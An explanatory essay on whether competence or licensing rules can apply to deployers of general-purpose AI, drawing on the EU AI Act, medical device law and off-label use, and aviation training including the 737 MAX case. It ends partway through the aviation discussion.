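# Can deployer competence requirements work for general-purpose AI models with no fixed use?

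## What is a deployer competence requirement?

A deployer competence requirement is a legal or professional rule that lets an organisation or a professional use a system only if they, or their staff, have the right knowledge, skill or training. A driving licence is a familiar parallel. Hospitals and airlines work under competence requirements, and since February 2025 the European Union has had a mild version for artificial intelligence in its AI Act. Whoever wrote the traditional rules already knew what the product was for. A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, has no settled use, and it is far from obvious that a competence rule can work without one.

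### Developer, deployer and user

Suppose an insurance broker buys an AI assistant for all 300 of its employees. The company that built and sells the assistant is the developer (the AI Act calls it the provider). The broker is the deployer. A claims handler who types a question into the assistant is a user. One day she asks it to translate a policyholder's letter, and the next day she asks whether a flood clause covers a burst pipe. A colleague in personnel has it sort job applications. Nobody at the broker had any of these tasks in mind when the firm signed the contract.

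The Act, as amended in July 2026, defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity (reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), "authority" means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how people actually use it. So the broker, not the claims handler, is the deployer while she works within its procedures and under its control, and the broker remains the deployer even if it hands the work to a contractor. A broker who works alone is both deployer and user. The claims handler is not a deployer when she uses AI at home to plan her holiday.

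This division complicates any competence rule, because skill belongs to individual people while the Act puts its duties mostly on organisations. A rule must either require individuals to be examined or make organisations responsible for the skill of their people.

An AI product can also have more than one developer. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes between the company that builds a model, the company that trains it further for a special field, and the company that embeds it in a finished product. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The broker's assistant may well be one company's model inside another company's software, in which case both companies are developers. Teichmann still places some duties on the deployer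 because the deployer decides who uses the AI, for what tasks, and whether a human checks the result. The deployer has less of this control with a general assistant. The broker decides who gets an account, but its staff choose the task with each prompt.

### Three forms of competence rule

Competence rules come in three broad forms, which differ in who holds the permission and in whether there is a permission at all.

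| | Personal licence | Organisational authorisation | Training duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Permission for an individual | Permission for an organisation | An obligation to train staff, with no permission attached |
| What must be known | A set syllabus, often with a practical part | Enough, across the whole staff, to run the approved procedures and checks | Whatever suits the role and the tool, largely as the organisation judges it |
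| Who tests | An outside examiner | An inspector, who examines the organisation | Often nobody |
| How long the proof lasts | A fixed term, or until withdrawal; riskier work brings repeat tests | As long as the organisation keeps meeting the standard | There may be no proof beyond a training record, which ages as the tool changes |
| What failure costs | The individual's right to do the work | The organisation's right to operate | No right to use the tool; possibly a penalty or liability for harm |

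A personal licence remains valid when its holder changes jobs, and failing the test stops only that person from working. But it is expensive for a broker to put 300 people through an examination before anyone may ask the model for a translation. Under organisational authorisation, the examiner assesses the firm instead. A receptionist need not know much if the firm's procedures keep her from working on flood clauses and someone competent reads what goes out to clients. However, one bad inspection can close the whole firm.

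Both forms depend on proof of competence staying valid for some time. Most drivers never retake their test, which is tolerable because cars and roads change slowly. But a developer can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, and existing certificates won't reflect the change.

The training duty requires far less, and it is the form the EU chose for AI in general. *Article 4*, a page by the Spanish AI supervision agency AESIA, reproduces official questions and answers about the duty. They cover a case close to the broker's, in which a company's employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text. The company has to comply, and its staff should be told about specific risks such as hallucination, meaning false output that reads as if it were true. The company does not have to measure what its staff know or obtain a certificate, and an internal record of the training is enough.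 These answers predate the 2026 amendment, which relaxed the duty further.

A legislator might consider turning the training duty into a licence. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) advises against certification for now, arguing that nobody has a validated way to measure whether workers have learned what the duty is meant to teach them, so a certificate would make untested courses look rigorous. A good measuring instrument would answer that objection. The deeper objection, which starts from the idea of intended purpose, is that nobody could say what the instrument should measure.

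### Intended purpose

A product's intended purpose is the use its developer states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. American medical device law calls this "intended use". The stated use determines what the developer must test, which uses count as misuse, and what a trainer should teach the operator.

When a product has a narrow purpose, its users, patients and equipment can be specified, as they are for IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina. According to Innolitics' *K203629* (2021), a copy of the US Food and Drug Administration's record on the product, healthcare providers may use it to detect worse-than-mild diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The patients must be adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the disease, and the photographs must come from a Topcon NW400 camera. The program uses two images of each eye, one centred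 on the macula and the other on the optic disc.

A trainer could quickly write the course from that description. Staff must recognise an eligible patient, take four usable photographs with the right camera, and understand that a negative result does not rule out mild retinopathy or any other eye disease. An examiner could test all of this in a few hours. US regulations also define the product class by its use. The eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a "retinal diagnostic software device" as prescription software that evaluates eye images to screen for retinal disease.

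*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference between the two kinds of system to how engineers build them. For a task-specific system, engineers express a task as examples with known correct answers, and the system learns to reproduce those answers. A general-purpose language model learns by filling in missing words across large amounts of text. To do this, it forms an internal representation of language that can also be used for tasks it wasn't trained on. The lack of a fixed purpose therefore results from how the model is built, and a developer could not correct it by documenting the model more carefully.

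In examples from Wang and colleagues, the same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and help write code. The risks of these uses have little in common. Screening may discriminate against applicants, a story may be unsuitable for a child, a legal draft may contain fabrications or expose a client's secrets, and code may open a security hole. A course that prepared the broker's personnel department to deal with discrimination in hiring would teach its programmers almost nothing about code security.

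Product law still depends on a product's intended purpose, so lawyers have had to decide how to treat products that seem to lack one. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance suggests that developers of general-purpose systems could say they never designed them for any high-risk use. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system is subject to strict duties because of its intended purpose, such as ranking job applicants. If the developers' argument succeeds, most of the responsibility moves to the deployer.

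The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take nearly the opposite position. Under the draft, if a developer presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's marketing promotes them. Even the final guidelines would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

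The choice between these readings matters a lot for deciding who is liable, but it hardly matters for writing a test for the broker's staff. The assistant has no particular purpose on Savova's reading and may have almost every purpose on the Commission's, so the test writer can't derive a syllabus from either.

A deployer can also give a system its purpose. Under the Act, a deployer may take on the developer's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, and the European Commission notes that this can happen with general-purpose systems too. The broker might be in this position if it excluded no uses and its personnel department routinely ranked applicants with an assistant whose developer had clearly ruled that out. The purpose would then be specific enough to train for, but the broker would have set it after buying the assistant.

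### Incompetence and misuse

The AI Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour one could reasonably expect, which can include both honest mistakes and malice. A discussion of competence has to distinguish the two because competence rules address only the mistakes.

A deployer competence requirement can help prevent mistakes, but it doesn't prevent deliberate misuse. If a claims handler tells a policyholder about a court ruling that an AI assistant invented, she has failed to check the ruling, and a course or a colleague who reads her letters might have helped. Someone who has the assistant draft fake invoices knows what he is doing, and better training would make him more effective at it. A licensing body can revoke a fraudster's licence, and some bodies check criminal records before granting one, but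 these are checks on character that would work just as well or as badly without a test of skill.

Some cases fall between the two. An employee may know that clients' medical records must not go into the assistant but paste them in anyway because the workday is almost over. He means no harm, and he would pass a quiz on the rules. Similarly, someone who knows that the assistant makes things up may still accept its next answer without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. These people are competent if competence means knowledge, but not if it means reliable performance at work, and a written test will probably miss them.

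Use outside the stated purpose can also be good practice. Doctors often have sound reasons for prescribing approved medicines for purposes their makers never stated, which is called off-label use. So even for a fixed-purpose product, use outside the stated purpose is only a rough sign of incompetence. For a general-purpose model it is barely a sign at all, because it is hard to say which uses would fall outside the model's purpose.

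### The central objection

The case against competence rules for general-purpose models fits into a few lines:

1. A competence test needs content, something in particular that the candidate must know or be able to do.
2. That content comes from the uses of the product.
3. The uses of a general-purpose model cannot be listed.
4. So nobody can write a meaningful competence test for a general-purpose model.

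Each premise looks reasonable, but the argument needs strong versions of two of them. Premise 2 has to mean that content comes *only* from uses. If some of it could come from elsewhere, such as the ways these models typically fail, an examiner would have something to test before anyone listed a single task. Premise 3 is ambiguous. Nobody can list everything people will ever do with a model, but the broker's examiner would need only a decent list of what 300 people in insurance do with it, and perhaps only the part where mistakes are serious.

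Wang and colleagues' work on testing AI models gives the objection some support. They write that when a system has one task, evaluators know what to measure, can cover the range of inputs and can repeat each other's results. Without a task, evaluators fall back on general capabilities such as reasoning, and a model's score on those is often only weakly related to its performance in real work. A test of "general AI skill" for humans could have the same problem. But the parallel is only suggestive, because people can carry some skills from one setting to another. Learner drivers apply what they practised on one road to others, so a driving test doesn't need to specify every road. Experiments are needed to find out whether skill in using AI carries over between tasks in the same way.

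Velasco and colleagues' framework specifies what people should learn without starting from a list of uses. Everyone in an organisation learns the basics. People whose jobs require AI learn the limits and failure modes of the systems they use, and how to verify the output. Only those who operate or oversee high-risk systems undergo a documented assessment of competence, which the organisation repeats at least once a year or when the system changes. The framework suggests that there is something to teach about a general assistant, which counts against a strict reading of premise 2. However, it requires a formal assessment only for high-risk systems, where the law has already named the use.

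Medical device rules are the clearest example of competence requirements based on a stated use, and off-label practice shows whether premise 2 of the argument holds when professionals depart from that use. Aviation is also relevant to premise 2, because pilots train for events that nobody listed as well as those that somebody did. Experiments on whether a general skill of using AI exists and can be taught bear on the same premise. Lawyers' experience with chatbots is relevant too, because their profession, rather than the tool, defines their duty of competence.

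Records of what people do with general-purpose models bear on premise 3. So does use approval, in which the deployer reviews each new use before it begins, so the list of uses grows one entry at a time and nobody has to write it in advance. The EU's training duty raises doubt about how much premise 1 matters, because it is a competence rule that has no test. Measures on the developer's side don't affect any of the three premises. They matter if the conclusion is true and no one can meaningfully test the broker's staff, because the developer is then the obvious next candidate to carry the burden.

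## How do medical device rules decide who may use a device?

American law sorts medical devices by whether an ordinary person could use them safely from written instructions. Anyone may buy a device that meets this test, but only a licensed practitioner may use other devices or order their use. The test depends on the device's intended use, while the licence to practise medicine isn't specific to any device. A few devices and procedures also have their own training rules.

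### From intended use to "Rx only"

eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a device's labelling. "Objective" means that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer the intent from evidence, such as advertisements, sales talk, the product's design and how the firm distributes it. The firm's own account of its intentions isn't conclusive.

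The manufacturer must then supply adequate directions for that use. eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* defines these as directions that let a layperson use the device safely for its intended purposes. Directions can be inadequate because they omit one of those purposes or misstate how often to use the device, for how long, or how to prepare it. A leaflet can meet this standard for a home blood pressure monitor, but no leaflet can meet it for a hospital ventilator.

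The ventilator falls under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prescription devices* (2024), which covers devices that are safe only under the supervision of a suitably licensed practitioner. Under the regulation, adequate directions for use cannot be written for these devices, so the manufacturer is exempt from providing them. To qualify for the exemption, the manufacturer must sell the device only to licensed practitioners or on their order, and the label must carry "Rx only" or a similar warning. The manufacturer must still tell practitioners about, for example, hazards and contraindications, but it can leave this information out of the package if practitioners commonly know it.

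A manufacturer that can't write instructions for a layperson doesn't have to describe the competence a user needs instead. The regulation relies on state licences, and each state decides what it takes to get one. A medical licence certifies general training in medicine, so someone can hold one without ever having used a ventilator. Federal law relies on a licence even for IDx-DR, an eye-screening program whose training course would be easy to write, because it belongs to a class of prescription devices.

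The U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use* also allows the FDA to restrict a device to people with specific training or experience, but only if the FDA determines that safe and effective use requires it. The FDA may not exclude someone solely because they lack certification from a recognised medical specialty board. Congress allowed competence rules for specific devices, but only as exceptions that the FDA must justify.

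### Rules tied to one device or procedure

Mammography is one of the exceptions, though the exception comes from a separate law, the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992. Its regulations set requirements for the doctors who interpret mammograms, the technologists who take them and the physicists who check the equipment. Besides a medical licence, a new interpreting doctor needs at least 60 hours of education in mammography and must have read 240 examinations under supervision within six months. To stay qualified, the doctor must read 960 examinations every two years. Technologists need 40 hours of training, including 25 supervised examinations. Staff who move to a new type of mammography, as many did when digital machines replaced film, first need eight hours of training in it.

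It is hard to tell how much these staff requirements improved mammography. The US General Accounting Office reported in 1997 that facilities were complying better from one annual inspection to the next. But the Act introduced equipment standards, mandatory accreditation and inspections along with the staff requirements, and many facilities had already joined a voluntary accreditation scheme. Compliance is also only loosely related to how well a facility finds cancers.

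*Improvement in Mammography Interpretation Skills in a Community Radiology Practice after Dedicated Teaching Courses* (Linver and colleagues, 1992), a study from just before the Act took effect, comes closer to isolating the effect of training. It audited 38,633 cases at a practice whose radiologists attended short, intensive courses partway through the audit. The share of cancers the radiologists caught rose from 80% to 87%. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the radiologists may have improved because of another year's practice or because someone was counting their mistakes. The study also did not test the effect of legally requiring such courses.

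Germany's ordinance for operators of medical devices, the MPBetreibV, ties competence requirements even more closely to the specific device. Staff need suitable training or experience, as well as instruction in handling the particular device unless it is self-explanatory or they have already been instructed on an identically built one. For some riskier equipment, such as defibrillators and infusion pumps, the manufacturer or someone acting with its agreement must first test the device on site and instruct a person appointed by the hospital. That person can then teach colleagues.

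The exemption for identically built devices makes sense for infusion pumps, because two pumps of the same model work the same way. It would be hard to apply to a chatbot, because the underlying model may have changed since the nurse was last taught to use it, even if the screen looks the same.

American hospitals decide which surgeons are competent to use surgical robots. A hospital grants each surgeon "privileges", or permission to perform particular procedures there. For robotic surgery, it typically requires the surgeon to complete the manufacturer's course, practise on a simulator and perform the first few operations under an experienced colleague's supervision. No national standard sets the number of supervised operations, so a surgeon may qualify at one hospital but not at another.

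In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court considered a surgeon's first unsupervised robotic prostate operation, which followed two supervised ones. The patient suffered serious complications. The court held that the robot's manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital, as well as the surgeon, of the product's dangers, partly because the hospital decides who may operate with it. A deployer can set sensible competence rules only if the developer tells it what can go wrong.

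In all of these cases, whoever wrote the requirement knew the task. Mammography staff look for breast cancer, and the surgeon in *Taylor* was removing a prostate. That is why people can argue about whether 240 examinations or two supervised operations are enough.

### Off-label use

Medicine also has a competence rule for uses that aren't on a product's label. Once a product is on the market, a doctor may generally use it off-label, even if the FDA never reviewed that use. Some off-label uses are standard treatment, especially for children and people with rare diseases, two groups in which manufacturers run few trials.

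The FDA explains in the Federal Register (2021) that it generally doesn't seek to interfere with healthcare providers' professional judgement about off-label uses, a position that Congress has written into law for devices. A device doesn't acquire a new intended use merely because its manufacturer knows that doctors use it off-label, and the manufacturer doesn't automatically have to write labelling for that use. A doctor may therefore have no instructions for an off-label use, and her permission comes from a general licence that covers the use without naming it.

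This arrangement relies on several safeguards outside device law. A doctor typically trains for seven years or more after college, much of it under supervision, and learns how bodies and diseases work, which is useful for both labeled and off-label uses. If she harms a patient, a court can ask whether she met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent colleague would have done in the same situation. Off-label use is not negligent in itself, but a doctor who can't point to evidence or accepted practice has a weak defense. The threat of a malpractice suit therefore gives her a reason to check for such support first. The threat protects patients less when their injuries look like the natural course of their disease, because they may never sue.

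The evidence of harm from off-label use is better for drugs than for devices. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed 46,021 patients in Quebec whose doctors recorded the reason for each prescription. The rate of adverse events was 19.7 per 10,000 person-months for off-label prescriptions and 12.5 for on-label ones. After adjustment for differences between patients and drugs, the off-label rate was 44% higher.

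Nearly all of the excess came from off-label prescriptions without strong scientific support, for which the adjusted rate was 54% higher. Those with strong support were about as safe as on-label prescriptions. This was an observational study, and doctors may turn to untested uses when a patient is already doing badly, so the drugs may not have caused all of the difference. Still, the pattern suggests that whether a use has been studied matters more than whether it is on the label. It also suggests that a licence and the threat of a lawsuit don't reliably stop doctors from going beyond the evidence.

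Off-label use shows that a competence test doesn't have to be based on a list of the product's uses. Medical licensing exams test knowledge of the field that nearly all uses of a drug fall within, without listing each use. But doctors have two advantages over users of a general-purpose model. An off-label drug or device has usually passed a review for at least one medical use, so there are data on its doses or common failures. Doctors also work within a single field, though a vast one. A claims handler who uses a model for a flood clause and then for a translation has left the field she trained in, if she trained in one.

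### A chatbot without a label

Doctors began to use chatbots clinically well before any regulator had reviewed one. In February 2024, Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners for *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, and a fifth reported using generative AI tools in clinical practice. Of those, 28% used them to suggest possible diagnoses. A general chatbot has no medical label, so this is not off-label use. Developers tend to disclaim a medical purpose even when they encourage medical questions. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

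Such a disclaimer isn't decisive in American law. The FDA's preamble in the Federal Register cites cases in which courts considered more than the label. One firm sold "incense" marked as not for drug use, but a court found from the overall circumstances that the firm meant it as a cocaine substitute. In another case, the defendants sold unlabelled balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert, and the court thought the missing label might even strengthen the case against them.

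A chatbot developer also couldn't rely on the rule that a manufacturer's knowledge of off-label use isn't enough to create a new intended use. According to a footnote in the preamble, that rule covers only products already legally marketed for at least one medical use. The FDA could therefore treat a developer's knowledge that doctors ask its chatbot for diagnoses as evidence of intent, even without other evidence.

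It is less clear whether the evidence would convince a court. The intention of someone selling laughing gas at a rock concert is easy to infer, because the buyers want it to get high. Most chatbot users want help with an email or some code, so a developer can plausibly argue that it intends medical use no more than a search engine company does. That argument weakens once the developer builds a separate product for health questions.

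Some sellers of health apps largely ignore the distinction. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) reports a November 2024 search of app stores and the web for health applications based on language models. It lists 16 that were on or close to the market, none of them approved as a medical device in the EU or the US. One, a blood pressure app with an estimated five million downloads, opened with a notice that it was no substitute for professional advice. It then offered an "AI Doctor", which ran on GPT-4 and presented itself as a cardiologist or another specialist.

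When a tester reported chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, the app suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. It didn't mention a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung that can kill within hours. Today's models would probably do better than GPT-4, but the regulatory failure doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. Freyer and colleagues argue that the app was a medical device because of its claimed purpose, whatever its opening notice said. And because the app went straight to patients, no practitioner's licence could make up for the missing directions.

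### Risk management without a starting point

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also begins with the manufacturer's stated purpose. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains what happens when that purpose does not stay fixed. A manufacturer first defines the device's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then lists hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and adds safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. After launch, it monitors whether those estimates hold. The initial definition covers who the users are and what training they need, so a vague purpose makes the training requirement vague before risk estimation begins.

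Onitiu and colleagues imagine a language model that reads chest X-rays and patient notes to help general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. One doctor asks it to look for signs of cancer. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers. In the researchers' view, the second prompt widens the intended use from lung cancer to lung disease in general.

That seems too strong, because a doctor's prompt can't change what the manufacturer meant to sell. In American terms, the question about the abscess is off-label use. But the practical difficulty remains, because the manufacturer estimated how often the model misses cancers, and those figures are little help in predicting how often it misses abscesses. The second doctor couldn't have asked the question with an older program that only returned a cancer score.

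As a remedy, Onitiu and colleagues propose that the manufacturer work backwards to a statement of purpose from likely users, new hazards and different use cases. This could work for a model specialised in medicine, the only kind they discuss, because the manufacturer can at least assume that the user is asking about a patient. The developer of a general assistant can't make that assumption.

### What regulators have settled

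Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts that in 2016 the US Congress exempted clinical decision support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. One is that the software isn't intended to analyse medical images. Another is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In effect, the clinician's competence replaces the FDA's review. The exemption doesn't cover software for patients.

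The FDA loosened its reading of these criteria in January 2026. It now intends to ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). For example, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a program may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, as long as a clinician stays involved and the program doesn't analyse the image itself.

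Independent review is a hard condition for a language model to meet. In *FDA loosens the reins*, the law firm McDermott warns developers to consider whether clinicians can get enough information about training data to carry out the review. A model can also produce a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. A doctor who knows the disease well may still spot a bad recommendation, and trials have tested how often physicians do. But the exemption does not require doctors to learn how language models fail.

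For generative AI that does count as a device, the FDA has so far mostly asked questions. It published a discussion paper in August 2026, which FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. The paper would grade risk by what the software does, from offering information to acting on its own, and by how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that functions for patients might need tighter controls because laypeople are less able to recognise errors. This applies the old distinction between laypeople and practitioners to checking an output instead of following directions.

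The FDA's discussion paper doesn't change which products are regulated. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't explain which generative functions are devices. The agency does say that a manufacturer must evaluate its finished device, and that evaluating the general-purpose model inside it isn't enough. So a company that builds a triage tool on someone else's model has to state the tool's purpose and test it for that purpose. But a doctor can ask the underlying chatbot the same question and get an answer that nobody has evaluated for that purpose.

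The FDA is also considering tests of the device's own competence, modelled on medical training and licensing. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that pass marks should follow from a device's design requirements, but that the FDA doesn't discuss how manufacturers should write those requirements for a product with such varied outputs. Testing a device therefore raises the same problem as testing the broker's staff. The agency received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

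In the meantime, companies have an incentive to stay outside the rules. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told the same outlet that most generative tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by doing only administrative work. The FDA did not regulate commercial chatbots, although some patient advocates and researchers want it to.

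European regulators have also kept intended purpose as the test. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group revised its software guidance in June 2025, and whether software is a device still depends on the medical purpose its manufacturer gives it. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model intended to inform diagnosis or treatment is likely to be a medical device, while one intended for general health information may escape device law and face only data protection and consumer rules. The same model could give the same answer in both cases. A doctor's licence would still oblige her to judge whether the answer is right, but a patient at home lacks the training to do so, and no device rule obliges the developer to write directions that would make up for it.

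## How does aviation license operators and train for events nobody listed?

A pilot's licence is much narrower than a doctor's, which covers devices the doctor has never used. To fly an airliner, a pilot needs a general certificate and a separate permission for that type of aircraft, and the airline needs its own permission. These layers work because regulators know the aircraft and the operation in advance. But airlines have also had to prepare crews for failures nobody predicted, and drone regulators have had to license operations too varied to list.

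### The pilot's permissions

In the United States, a pilot certificate grants broad permissions, such as flying privately or for pay. Ratings on the certificate limit these to a category of aircraft, such as aeroplanes or gliders, and often to a class within it, such as single-engine land aeroplanes. Under eCFR's *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements*, anyone who commands a large aircraft or a jet aeroplane also needs a type rating, which covers one design and its close variants. Someone who learned to fly in one light single-engine aeroplane can therefore fly many others without a new test, but needs separate type ratings for the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737.

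Some training requirements depend on a feature of the aircraft instead of its type. Pilots need extra training for aeroplanes with a tailwheel or an engine of more than 200 horsepower. Before commanding a pressurised aircraft that can fly above 25,000 feet, a pilot must learn how long people stay conscious without extra oxygen and practise an emergency descent. This training addresses the hazards of flying that high, whatever the flight is for. A rule for AI could similarly require training for deployers of assistants that can send emails or run code.

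By contrast, the same regulation requires pilots of aircraft with "simplified flight controls" to train on the specific model. Software does much of the flying in such aircraft, so skill with one design may not carry over to another.

Pilots also have to keep proving their competence. In Europe a type rating lasts one year, and airline pilots traditionally take a simulator check every six months. For decades these checks measured whether the pilot could fly a set of known manoeuvres within fixed tolerances, according to the *Evidence-Based Training Implementation Guide* (2024) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. A typical manoeuvre is handling an engine failure just after the aircraft has become too fast to stop on the runway.

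### The airline's permissions

An airline needs an operator certificate as well as qualified pilots. The certificate comes with a document called operations specifications, which sets out what the airline may do. eCFR's *Contents of operations specifications* requires a scheduled airline's document to list every aircraft by serial number and every airport the airline regularly uses. The document also covers routes, maintenance intervals and whether the airline may carry hazardous materials. The airline may not use an aircraft or airport that isn't listed, but it can apply to amend the document.

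The list is less detailed for companies whose business is harder to predict. Charter airlines must list their aircraft and areas of operation, but not every airport. The specifications for on-demand operators, such as air taxis, give the kind and area of operations and the categories and classes of aircraft, but list only some aircraft individually. The regulator licenses air taxi firms even though they can't predict where their customers will want to go months later.

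This counts against a strict reading of the claim that nobody can list a general-purpose model's uses, since a list can name kinds of use without naming individual tasks. But "charter flights within the United States" is a useful entry because such flights pose similar dangers wherever they land. "Correspondence with policyholders" is less useful because it covers both a change of address and the refusal of a claim, which carry different risks.

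### What Boeing left out

Regulators, airlines and pilots all depend on the manufacturer to tell them what the aircraft does. The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, shows what can happen when the manufacturer doesn't tell them.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted higher and further forward, so they tended to push the nose up when it was already pointing steeply upwards. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. If that sensor's reading stayed falsely high, MCAS would push the nose down again after the pilot had corrected it.

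Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training. The FAA treated the MAX as a variant of the 737 covered by the same type rating, so it only had to decide how much training pilots needed on the differences.

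In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials responsible for training agreed, believing that MCAS could act only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre, but Boeing had already extended it to low speeds. Pilots moving to the MAX took a computer course of an hour or two that didn't explain MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

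In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading on Lion Air Flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than twenty times. The crew did not know the system existed, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had experienced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely.

Boeing responded by reminding pilots of the existing procedure for a tail that moves by itself, and named MCAS to airlines only a few days later. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 switched off the motor that moves the tail, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

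The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise an MCAS failure as a familiar fault. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by making the tail move, but had not simulated the faulty sensor. In a real flight, the sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, which made the fault much harder to recognise. Pilots who were not ready for the real failure would have passed a competence test based on Boeing's assumptions.

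Indonesia's investigators listed the missing information in manuals and training among nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. Others included the reliance on one sensor, a repair shop's miscalibration of that sensor, and the airline's poor handling of earlier faults. Better-informed pilots might have saved one or both flights, but the design was a more basic failure than the training, because it let one faulty sensor repeatedly override the pilots.

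The FAA's conditions for returning the MAX to service in November 2020 addressed the software first. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too steeply, and can't overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. The manual now describes the system, and pilots must complete simulator training that includes a demonstration of MCAS before flying the MAX. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU tested the proposed training with airline crews before approving it. Congress also passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command.

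### Training for surprises

Even an honest manufacturer can't predict every failure. According to a literature review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), competence-based training has spread because it has become impossible to train pilots for everything that could happen in a modern cockpit. Pilots could also rehearse for traditional checks because they knew which manoeuvres were coming.

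The alternative is evidence-based training, which the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, set out in its *Manual of Evidence-Based Training* (Document 9995, 2013). A new edition replaced the manual in April 2026. The training is based on evidence about what goes wrong in airline flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, this evidence included data from 3 million flights and over 9,000 observations of crews at work. Analysts used such data to decide which topics pilots should train for and how often.

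An airline can replace the traditional checks with a three-year programme of six modules, typically totalling 48 hours in a simulator. Each module begins with a realistic flight in which an instructor assesses the crew. The pilots then practise difficult manoeuvres to maintain their hand-flying skills. They spend most of the remaining time on further scenarios, in which the instructor works on each pilot's weaknesses.

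The instructor assesses nine competencies:

- applying knowledge
- applying procedures and complying with regulations
- communication
- managing the flight path with automation
- managing the flight path by hand
- leadership and teamwork
- problem solving and decision making
- situation awareness and managing information
- managing workload

Each competency comes with behaviours that an instructor can observe. IATA's behaviours for communication, for example, include checking that the other person has understood important information.

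The programme also groups malfunctions by the demands they place on the crew. UK CAA's *ORO.FC.231 Evidence-based training* lists five characteristics: how urgently the crew must act, how complex the problem is, how far it reduces control of the aircraft, whether instruments fail, and how much the consequences need managing. Every pilot must face at least one malfunction with each characteristic. A pilot who handles one malfunction well counts as proficient in others with the same characteristics, so the airline doesn't have to cover every part that could break.

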